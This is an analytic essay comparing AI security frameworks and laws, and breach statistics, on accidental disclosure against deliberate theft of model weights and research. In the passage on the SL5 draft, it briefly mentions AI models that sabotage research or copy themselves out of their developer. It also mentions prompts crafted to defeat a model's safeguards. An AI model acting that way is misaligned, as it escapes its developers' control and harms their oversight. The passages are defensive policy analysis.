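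Even so, most of their vectors describe what an adversary does. In elicitation, for instance, someone steers a seemingly innocent conversation so that an employee reveals more than they realise. But a researcher may describe an unpublished technique in a conference talk without any prompting, while a rival in the audience simply listens. The vector for former employees comes closer to covering this case because it includes people who pass on knowledge without realising it is secret, but no vector covers a current employee who does the same unprompted.

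Some measures against accidental disclosure appear early, at ISL2. Staff learn that adversaries may want their knowledge, and managers limit who receives sensitive results. The company must review any plan to train a model on documents that contain insights, since the model might repeat them to outsiders. It must also keep error messages in public products from revealing how a model works.

The review of publications and media appearances first appears at ISL4, the level meant to defend against state attackers. A company could complete ISL3, with code names for its compartments and labels on its files, and still have nobody checking conference slides. The researchers group this review with limits on travel and social media, which restrict employees' personal activities. That may explain why it comes so late, but reading a colleague's slides takes far fewer resources than building an isolated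 network. Since the levels are not a compliance checklist, a company could sensibly adopt the review years before the rest of ISL4.

Some technical measures at the higher levels would stop a careless employee and a thief in the same way. At ISL3, a sensitive file carries a label that can prevent staff from synchronising it to an unapproved cloud service. At ISL4, the operating system copies the label to any copies and exports of the file, and blocks them from unapproved destinations unless somebody records an exemption. These measures depend on somebody labelling the original correctly, and they don't protect ideas that researchers remember.

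### A draft for the strongest attackers

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues has a narrower purpose. Their task force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The first version, from March 2026, therefore covers only work that companies must begin years ahead, such as putting up buildings and ordering specialised hardware.

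The draft's threat model consists of top-priority operations by the most capable states, and of AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the company. The draft treats such a model as a kind of insider, though this version has no measures specific to it. The threat model doesn't list accidents. Besides weights, the assets include research, software, and a model's inputs and outputs.

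Companies would keep all of this inside what the draft calls Red Zones, which have two interlocking entry doors and no windows unless safety rules require them. Two approved people must be present at all times. Guards must arrive within five minutes of an alarm, or within 15 if the sensitive material is locked away. Companies would keep the weights of the most capable models in an even more restricted part of the network, where only tested and signed code can run and nobody can write programs interactively.

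Many ordinary accidents would be hard to cause in such a place. An engineer couldn't run a hurried script that copied the weights to the wrong folder, and an AI agent couldn't post screenshots to GitHub from a network with no outside connection. But these restrictions are designed to stop spies, and they prevent accidents only where they apply. A company working under this draft would still have a public website, a press office and software to release, and accidents could still happen there.

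In one small case, the draft's focus on attackers narrows a general control. The draft is an overlay on SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, so it reproduces selected controls and adds details for AI companies. This control requires an organisation to examine information passing between two systems and block anything "unsanctioned". NIST's explanation covers both malicious code and information that should not leave the system it came from. Thiergart and colleagues specify only adversarial content, such as poisoned training data and prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards. As a result, the draft's version applies to incoming content, while NIST's could also catch a confidential file on its way out.

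The current draft states that SL5 also needs most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so it would be unfair to conclude that its drafters think accidents unimportant. Later versions will build on the baseline that the US Defense Department uses for secret information in the cloud. But a company that read only the current draft would miss the baseline controls, including the two in NIST's catalogue that deal most directly with accidental disclosure.

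### Publication and spills in NIST's catalogue

NIST's catalogue is for organisations of every kind and addresses human error as well as hostile attacks. Its control AC-22, on publicly accessible content, requires an organisation to decide who may publish information, train them to recognise what is not public, review material before it goes out, and periodically check what is already public.

The review before publication might have kept the source map out of Claude Code if the reviewer had opened the package. It would have been less likely to protect the draft announcement in Anthropic's content system, because nobody there thought they were publishing anything. The periodic check could have found the draft, but only if the checkers had queried the file store as an outsider could.

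Control IR-9 deals with spills, in which information ends up on a system not authorised to hold it. The required response does not depend on finding out who caused the spill. The organisation puts somebody in charge, identifies the information, and warns the right people through a channel the spill has not affected. It then isolates the affected system, erases the information and looks for other systems that may have received it.

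This procedure works well when a researcher copies unreleased weights into general office storage. The security team can find the copy, erase it and check which backups include it. The procedure works less well once strangers have their own copies, as happened with Claude Code's source.

NIST also publishes three baselines, which are starting sets of controls for systems where a failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. AC-22 is in all three, and IR-9 is in none. An organisation that relies on the baselines alone could have rules for preventing a mistaken publication but no prepared response to a spill. FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, adds IR-9 to its own high baseline, and RAND requires that baseline at SL4. A company following RAND's levels would therefore meet both NIST controls by SL4, although neither is named in RAND's lists.

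The catalogue's weakness for an AI company is its breadth. It has about a thousand controls and refinements, none written specifically for model weights. A security team has to work out that a checkpoint in the wrong storage account counts as a spill, or that a package on a public registry counts as publicly accessible content.

### European law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, meaning they could cause large-scale harm. Article 55 requires these developers to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, but it doesn't define "adequate" or distinguish accidents from attacks.

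Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, goes further by listing "accidental model leakage" among the risks that protection should consider, alongside unauthorised releases, cyberattacks and model theft. It also suggests securing algorithms, servers and datasets as well as weights. A recital creates no duty of its own, but it helps courts and regulators interpret the law. A developer that protected its weights well against hackers but had nothing to stop an employee from publishing them by mistake would therefore find it harder to argue that its security was adequate.

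The EU's Code of Practice for these developers, published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Its security commitment covers unauthorised releases, unauthorised access and theft. It doesn't name accidental leakage, which comes first in the recital's list, though a mistaken upload could count as an unauthorised release. Developers must set a security goal that names the threat actors they intend to stop, including at least insiders and non-state outsiders. A goal defined by threat actors doesn't easily cover honest mistakes.

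Some of the Code's detailed measures help against both accidental disclosure and theft. For example, developers should keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, which would reveal forgotten copies as well as suspicious ones. These duties no longer apply once a developer makes the weights public, and a model is also exempt if anyone can download a more capable one.

The older General Data Protection Regulation is much clearer about accidents. Its definition of a personal data breach expressly includes accidental loss and disclosure, and companies normally have to notify a regulator within 72 hours unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A company that exposes European users' conversations by mistake therefore has a duty to report the breach, subject to that exception. Its duties after exposing a training technique would be much less definite, because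 a technique isn't personal data.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by internal or external parties. This wording doesn't depend on motive. If an employee sends unreleased weights to a public site by mistake, the company has not authorised the transfer, so a framework that ignored such errors would arguably be incomplete.

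The law's reporting duty is narrower. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, but unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, counts as one only if it results in death or injury. This part of the definition would not cover the theft of an unreleased model if nobody had yet been harmed, nor would it cover an accidental upload, however many people had downloaded the file.

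Of these AI laws, the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 recognised accidental disclosure most plainly. It listed the "inadvertent release" of a model's weights as a safety incident, together with theft, unauthorised access and escape. The developer would have had to report the release if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if no harm had followed.

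Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after agreeing with legislators to amend it along the lines of California's law, so the June text may not match what developers must now report. California's definition of an incident does not mention inadvertent release, and any New York provision that copied it would drop the June text's explicit reference to it.

### What the companies have committed to

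Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a policy that links stronger safeguards to more capable models. They revise these policies often, and this section compares versions from 2025. All three policies address severe harm from powerful models, so their security sections focus on keeping the weights from people who might misuse them.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the most specific about attackers. Its ASL-3 security standard, which the company first applied in May 2025, aimed to stop weight theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, and Anthropic's August 2026 risk report made much the same exclusions.

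Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework tied its recommendations to RAND's levels, from SL2 for some dangerous capabilities up to SL4 for a model that could automate AI research. But Google DeepMind said it meant the principles behind the levels, not RAND's benchmark measures. This leaves engineers free to find better methods, but a model could also have protection in line with SL2 without the training on wrong settings or the searches for stray copies, which are benchmark measures.

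OpenAI's Preparedness Framework described types of control, such as layered defences, restricted access and independent audits, but did not tie them to a RAND level. That makes it harder for outsiders to judge which attackers the company expected to stop.

None of the three policies had a separate category for accidental disclosure. Restricted access and fewer copies would reduce it, but the companies presented these measures as protection against theft. The commitments centred on weights, so much of what companies have exposed by mistake fell outside them. Anthropic's two leaks in March 2026 therefore did not break its promises about weight security.

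The companies also have ordinary security programmes for customers' data and office systems, and their general policies may well deal with mistakes there. But those policies are mostly internal, whereas outsiders can use the published frameworks to hold a company to its commitments.

| Framework | Main assets | Attackers in view | Treatment of accidents | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2024 | Weights | All five classes | Treats mistakes as openings for attackers; several SL1 and SL2 measures prevent them | Voluntary |
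| Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, 2026 | Algorithmic insights | All five classes | Names careless sharing as a major risk; reviews publications only from ISL4 | Voluntary |
| Thiergart and colleagues, 2026 | Top models, research, software, inputs and outputs | The most capable states; misaligned AI | Not in the threat model; relies on other baselines | Voluntary draft |
| NIST SP 800-53 | Any information | Any | Specific controls for publication (AC-22) and spills (IR-9) | Required for US federal systems |
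| EU AI Act | Models with systemic risk | Not limited to a class | Recital 115 mentions accidental leakage | Binding, except the recital |
| EU Code of Practice | Mainly weights | At least insiders and non-state outsiders | Not named; the register of copies helps | Voluntary |
| California's SB 53 | Unreleased weights | Internal or external parties | Not named; the wording may cover them | Binding |
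| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 text | Frontier models and their weights | Includes sophisticated actors | Names inadvertent release | Amended after passage |
| Anthropic's policy, 2025 | Weights | Criminals, corporate spies, most insiders | No separate category | Company commitment |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | Weights | Depends on the RAND level | No separate category | Company commitment |
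| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Mainly weights | Not tied to a RAND level | No separate category | Company commitment |

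## Do the frameworks give determined theft too much weight?

Many of the known leaks at AI companies began with somebody's mistake, yet most of the frameworks written for these companies describe defences against attackers. Someone who compared the two might conclude that the drafters had prepared for the wrong danger. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. Most documented losses are accidental or opportunistic.
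2. The frameworks written for AI companies aim mainly at determined attackers.
3. Effort spent on one danger comes out of the effort available for the other.
4. Accidental losses do about as much harm as thefts.

The argument depends on all four. For example, if a stolen model would do far more harm than a leaked document, preventing theft could deserve most of the money even if theft were rare.

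Privacy lawyers come closest to arguing that the frameworks give determined theft too much weight. *You've been warned* (2025), from the London law firm Slaughter and May, argues that businesses often overlook accidental breaches because they concentrate on cyber-attacks. SC Media UK reports a similar complaint, that organisations have strengthened their digital defences but neglected physical and procedural safeguards. Both concern ordinary employers and personal data, so applying the complaint to a framework for model weights requires further argument.

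### What the breach statistics count

There seem to be no published breach rates for AI companies alone. The nearest evidence covers organisations of every kind, and accidents make up anywhere from under a tenth to about three quarters of the incidents in it.

The low figure comes from the US telecoms company Verizon, which collects cases from almost a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers. The executive summary, Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), covers more than 22,000 breaches and attributes 8 per cent to errors. The full text, Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), counts 1,750 breaches caused by errors. The most common errors were sending information to the wrong recipient, storing it without proper access controls, and losing items. Verizon counts an incident as a breach only if somebody has confirmed that data reached an unauthorised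 party, so an open storage bucket that no outsider is known to have read does not qualify.

Verizon also has a separate category for misuse, which accounts for just under 4 per cent of breaches. In 60 per cent of those cases the motive was convenience, as when an employee emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Adding these convenience cases to the errors would bring the share of breaches without hostile intent to roughly 10 per cent.

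The high figure comes from Britain, where organisations must report most personal data breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO's *Performance overview* gives 17,431 reports for 2025/26, up from 12,412 the year before. According to Slaughter and May, about 75 per cent of the reports in the first quarter of 2025 were "non-cyber". Chubb Bulleid's *ICO Statistics on Data Security Incidents* puts the share at 73 per cent a year earlier and lists emails sent to the wrong recipient as the most common type.

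Non-cyber breaches can include deliberate theft as well as accidents. ICO's *Incident categories* uses the term for any breach without a clear online or technological element involving a malicious third party, which covers both a misdirected email and a burglar taking paper files. The 75 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of accidents.

| Figures | What they count | Share due to mistakes | Main distortion |
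|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon, 2026 | Confirmed disclosures in 145 countries | 8 per cent | Bulk collection of extortion and espionage cases lowers it |
| UK reports, from Slaughter and May, early 2025 | Personal data breaches that organisations reported | At most about 75 per cent | A duty to report even small mistakes raises it |
| RAND, 2024 | More than 20,000 publicly recorded US breaches | Over 11 per cent | Notification laws mostly concern personal data |

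Most of the gap probably comes from the counting rules. A British hospital that posts a letter to the wrong address may have to report it, and Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit* names health, education and childcare as the sectors that report most. Verizon, however, has expanded its bulk collection of cases from big extortion and espionage campaigns. The share of breaches it attributes to errors fell from 25 per cent in the 2024 edition to 12 and then 8, although it says errors caused breaches slightly more often than the year before. The share could still fall because the total number of breaches had grown. Computer Weekly reports that errors still made up 14 per cent of breaches in Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

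Accidents alone are a majority only in the British figures. The premise also includes opportunists, whom Verizon does not count separately. In breaches where Verizon could classify the outside attacker, organised criminals were the largest group and state-affiliated attackers appeared in close to 15 per cent. Some criminals choose a victim and persist, but many take whatever they can reach, so accidents and opportunism together probably do account for most losses.

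However, this supports the argument less than it seems to. The second of RAND's five security levels is meant to stop professional opportunists, so a company plagued by them has a reason to finish the lower levels before buying protection against states, which is roughly the order RAND already recommends.

### Thefts that nobody recorded

Skilled thieves try to leave no trace, while an accidental disclosure often sits on a public website until somebody finds it. The public record could therefore greatly understate the share of incidents that are thefts. Suppose it contains ten accidents for every theft, and that outsiders hear about 80 per cent of accidents but only 5 per cent of thefts. There would then be 20 actual thefts for every 12.5 actual accidents, so theft would be more common.

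Those percentages are invented, and accidents go unrecorded too. Verizon says that security researchers find most misconfigured storage, and that it does not know how often someone less scrupulous had already copied the data. It also reports some 858,000 events involving generative AI tools, detected by software that monitors employees' risky transfers. Around 27,000 of these, or about 3 per cent, concerned research and technical documents. Few of those are likely to appear in any count of breaches, because nobody has confirmed that an outsider read the documents.

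The objection about hidden thefts also needs a limit, or it could justify any estimate of the number of thefts. Evidence of a theft can come out later through a prosecution or a defector, or because somebody posts the stolen model online and users recognise its answers, as they did with the model leaked from Mistral's customer. A government that used stolen weights only for its own secret research would leave few of these clues. The lack of a confirmed weight theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how many have.

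General breach figures are also a much poorer guide to the risk to an AI company's unreleased model than to the risk to its customers' records. In Verizon's data, 98 per cent of the breaches caused by errors exposed personal information. Attackers often want other information, and they took intellectual property in 32 per cent of breaches, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, which summarises a report by IBM.

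### What the drafters wrote and what companies spend

As written, the AI frameworks do focus mainly on attackers. RAND defines its levels by the attackers they should stop, and the companies' own policies describe their security measures as protection against theft or misuse. Recent advice has the same emphasis. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society what the field should do next. They ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first. None of the top ten items dealt specifically with accidental disclosure, though the third, tighter permissions for AI agents, would prevent some of it.

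But outsiders can't infer much about a company's budget from a framework about theft. The same company may follow general standards that cover mistaken publication, and may pay a large team to manage its cloud settings. Critics can show that the documents are weighted towards theft, but they can't show the same of the defences without knowing how AI companies divide their security spending.

Outsiders also have a reason to write mostly about theft. A company that publishes its own source code by mistake suffers much of the damage itself, so it has a motive to prevent a repeat. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies bear only a fraction of the harm when somebody compromises an AI system. For example, if a foreign adversary hid a back door in a model for use in wartime, the developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime. Competition further weakens a company's motive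 to protect its systems, because a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not.

Nevo's reasoning also applies to some accidents. When a chatbot company exposes its users' conversations, most of the harm falls on the users. Legislators have responded with privacy laws that hold the company responsible, but the law on stolen weights is less developed. A framework that concentrates on theft may be filling that gap.

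### Shared controls and scarce staff

Removing surplus copies or unnecessary access protects against both accidental disclosure and determined theft, so spending money on it doesn't neglect either. How much other security work protects against both depends on how attackers get in. Verizon worked with Anthropic to study 793 people and groups that Anthropic had acted against for misusing its models between March 2025 and February 2026. Fewer than 2.5 per cent of the attack techniques these users sought help with were rare. The median technique already appeared in 55 known malicious programs or hacking tools.

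Verizon concluded that organisations needed to keep pace with faster attacks, not reinvent their defences. On that view, the routine work that prevents accidents also provides much of the protection against theft. But Verizon warned that AI was changing so quickly that this conclusion might be obsolete before anyone read it. The study also included only people whom Anthropic had caught, so it could have missed a careful intelligence service that avoided detection.

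Sharing has limits, because somebody still has to do the work. Verizon's figures on software flaws that attackers are known to exploit suggest that many security teams have no time to spare:

| | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Such flaws to fix in the median organisation | 11 | 16 |
| Share fully fixed | 38 per cent | 26 per cent |
| Median time to a full fix | 32 days | 43 days |

In each of the four years studied, organisations fixed only 30 to 40 per cent of cases within the first week, however experienced they were. Verizon suggested this might be close to a practical limit. Weak passwords and excessive permissions in suppliers' cloud systems lasted much longer, and half were still unresolved after almost eight months.

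A team in that position has to choose, because if its engineers spend a month preparing for attacks through electrical signals, they have a month less for closing old accounts. The largest AI companies can presumably hire more people than the typical organisation in the data, but senior engineers who understand both the models and the security systems are hard to find, and executives can follow only so many projects.

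Other resources do not transfer as easily. A specialist in radio shielding would not otherwise be checking software packages before release. Nevo wants the US government to pay for or direct much of the most expensive work, including secure data centres that would cost tens of billions of dollars. Cancelling those data centres would not give any company a better release process. Security spending may also compete mainly with product development, so a company could increase its effort against both dangers at once. The premise is therefore reasonable for staff time and management attention, but not for security budgets as a whole.

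### The harm done and the harm feared

The claim of comparable harm is the weakest of the four, judging by incidents so far. The known accidents at AI companies exposed passwords, private chats, unreleased product plans and source code. None is publicly known to have exposed the weights of a frontier model.

A thief with those weights would have a working model that the developer could not control. RAND thinks the risks from future models could extend beyond the owner's commercial loss to national security. If the model were as good at finding software flaws as Claude Mythos Preview, the victims could include organisations that had never dealt with the developer.

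The harm from stolen frontier weights depends partly on who steals them. A government that already has a model nearly as good gains a few months, and a group without enough computing power may gain very little. These points lower the estimated harm, but it would have to be much lower to match that of a leaked product plan.

Accidents can still be disastrous for individuals. Slaughter and May argue that non-cyber breaches often harm people more than attacks do, and cite the British Ministry of Defence's disclosure of data on Afghans seeking to move to Britain. In 2022 an official emailed out a spreadsheet with the details of almost 19,000 applicants, many of whom feared reprisals from the Taliban. A company that stores millions of intimate conversations could also put people in danger by mistake. Deciding whether that danger matters more than a foreign government's gain from a stolen model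 requires moral as well as technical judgement.

It is also a little unfair to compare the accidents that have happened with the worst theft that might happen. The worst accident would expose the weights themselves. In one respect, this would be worse than theft by a state, because anyone who found the file could keep a copy, whereas a state would have reason to preserve its advantage by keeping the weights to itself.

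### Where the next unit of money should go

Even if theft does more harm, a company should not necessarily spend its next dollar on preventing it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer expects 0.5 accidental disclosures a year, each costing it $20 million, and 0.02 thefts of its weights a year, each costing $5 billion. Multiplying each frequency by the loss per incident gives the expected loss per year.

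| | Accidents | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Expected events a year | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Loss per event | 20 | 5,000 |
| Expected loss a year | 10 | 100 |
| Reduction from one unit of spending | 40 per cent | 3 per cent |
| Yearly saving from that unit | 4 | 3 |

Theft has ten times the expected loss of accidents, yet the company saves more by spending the unit on accidents, because 40 per cent of 10 is more than 3 per cent of 100. Spending the unit on theft would save more only if it cut theft by more than 4 per cent. Nobody can predict the effect of a security measure on a foreign intelligence service to within a percentage point, so reasonable people could disagree about where the company should spend the unit. They could also disagree about how often theft happens. With 0.03 thefts a year instead of 0.02, a 3 per cent cut would save 4.5, which is more than the 4 saved by spending the unit on accidents.

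Whether a framework overweights theft therefore depends on where the next unit of spending would save more, not on the number of pages or the total budget given to each danger. Suppose every further unit removes the same percentage of the remaining loss. After the first unit, accidents cost the company 6 a year, and a second unit would save only 2.4. Spending on theft then gives the better return for the next eight units. The company would spend eight of its first ten units on theft and two on accidents, even though it was right to start with accidents.

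Controls that reduce both accidents and theft can do better than controls aimed at only one. If one unit spent on deleting surplus copies cut accidents by 20 per cent and theft by 3 per cent, it would save 2 on accidents and 3 on theft, or 5 in total.

The result also depends on what we assume about accidents. If one accident in 200 exposed the weights, at the same loss of 5,000, the expected loss from accidents would rise from 10 to about 22 a year. A unit that cut every kind of accident by 40 per cent would then save about 9. But few measures reduce every kind of accident equally. A check on software packages, for example, would do nothing about a wrong access setting.

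By this reasoning, the charge that the frameworks give determined theft too much weight is most convincing where they leave out cheap protections against accidental disclosure. RAND's first two levels, for example, don't include publication reviews, credential scans or expiring links. A company with none of these would probably gain more from adding them than from starting on the hardware for level 4. Once it has them, the argument for moving money away from preventing theft is much weaker.

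The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted made a similar distinction by ranking importance and cost-effectiveness separately. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance and a tamper-proof device for holding weights ranked eighth, but neither was among the six most cost-effective items. That list began with a shared library of security tools and guidance, specifications for expert test attacks, and incident response plans, which are useful no matter who caused the loss.

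These rankings warrant some caution. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells test attacks and security assessments to AI developers, and Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and workshop. Gekker and colleagues disclose this in detail, and RAND had independent reviewers examine the paper with the conflict in mind. Irregular's involvement may still have contributed to the high ranking of test attacks.

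### The charge that theft gets too little

Nevo holds nearly the opposite view from the privacy lawyers. Nevo writes that if US national security depended tomorrow on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would still be years away from managing it. No existing facility can both make full use of frontier systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Nevo also criticises Google DeepMind for planning only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures for comparable risks.

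Nevo's remedy is to prepare now, so that companies need not adopt every measure at once but can do so quickly if a model turns out to need it. The government would build small secure sites first and full-scale data centres afterwards, and the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would lead test attacks on important AI systems every quarter.

Comparing one unit of spending at a time works badly for this kind of project. Suppose a secure data centre costs 16 units and cuts theft by 80 per cent once it is finished. In the invented example, it saves 80 a year, or 5 for each unit spent, which is more than the first unit spent on accidents saves. But the first 15 units save nothing, because a half-built data centre protects no weights, so a manager who always chose the best immediate return would never start building it.

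Visible leaks make that choice easier to justify. When a newspaper reports an open storage bucket and customers complain, the company can show within a day that it has closed the bucket. If its defences against a foreign intelligence service work, it may have nothing to show. Privacy law adds to the pressure because it requires companies to report many breaches of personal data promptly, while there is no similar general duty to report stolen research or weights.

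However, privacy law exerts less pressure than the number of breach reports suggests. According to Decision Marketing, only 3 per cent of the breach reports made to the ICO in 2024/25 led to an investigation. Slaughter and May's *Cyber Enforcement* (2026) describes less enforcement by the ICO overall in 2025, with a significant focus on cyber and data security failings. A company that fears a fine therefore has good reason to keep hackers out as well as to stop misdirected emails. Privacy law probably draws attention to customers' records, however they get out, and away from weights and research.

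Publicity, too, can push companies to focus on either leaks or theft. In December 2026 the press reported widely that OpenAI and Anthropic were vulnerable to state hackers, which pressed both companies to do more to prevent theft. Such reports are rarer than stories about leaks, and the companies can dispute them without revealing much, as Anthropic did.

Support for this opposite charge is less broad than the number of publications suggests, because Nevo co-wrote RAND's 2024 study and is a senior author of the ranking by Gekker and colleagues. Anthropic's acknowledgment in August 2026 that its safeguards did not cover the most sophisticated state attackers is better corroboration, since the company had a commercial reason to say otherwise. That gap, and the years it takes to build new facilities, make a good argument for starting some of the defenses against states before accidental disclosure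 is fully under control.

### Whether anyone can keep a state out

Some of the experts RAND interviewed believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The technical part of the case is that a developer has to keep its weights on working machines to earn money from them, and that an adversary with a thousand specialists and several years needs to find only one way in.

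The rest of the case is that strict isolation and a rebuilt supply chain would slow a company's work so much that its managers might refuse them, adopt weaker measures and still claim the higher level. That false claim could leave the company worse off than making no claim, because staff and governments would trust it.

If the pessimists are right, money spent on stopping such an operation barely reduces theft, and the company should spend it elsewhere, though not necessarily on preventing accidents. The company could defend against weaker attackers, or prepare for a hostile government having the model, for example by helping other organisations fix the software flaws the model can find. It could also decide not to train a model that it has no hope of protecting.

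But this argument applies only to the top of the scale. Even the most capable states run few top-priority operations and many more of the kind RAND's level 4 is meant to stop. Delay also helps, because a thief who needs three years instead of one gets a model that is two years further out of date.

Nevo promises to stop the overwhelming majority of attackers and leave open the option of resisting the strongest, which is a more limited promise than the one the pessimists reject. Neither side can do much to prove the other wrong until somebody builds a level 5 facility and lets a capable team attack it.
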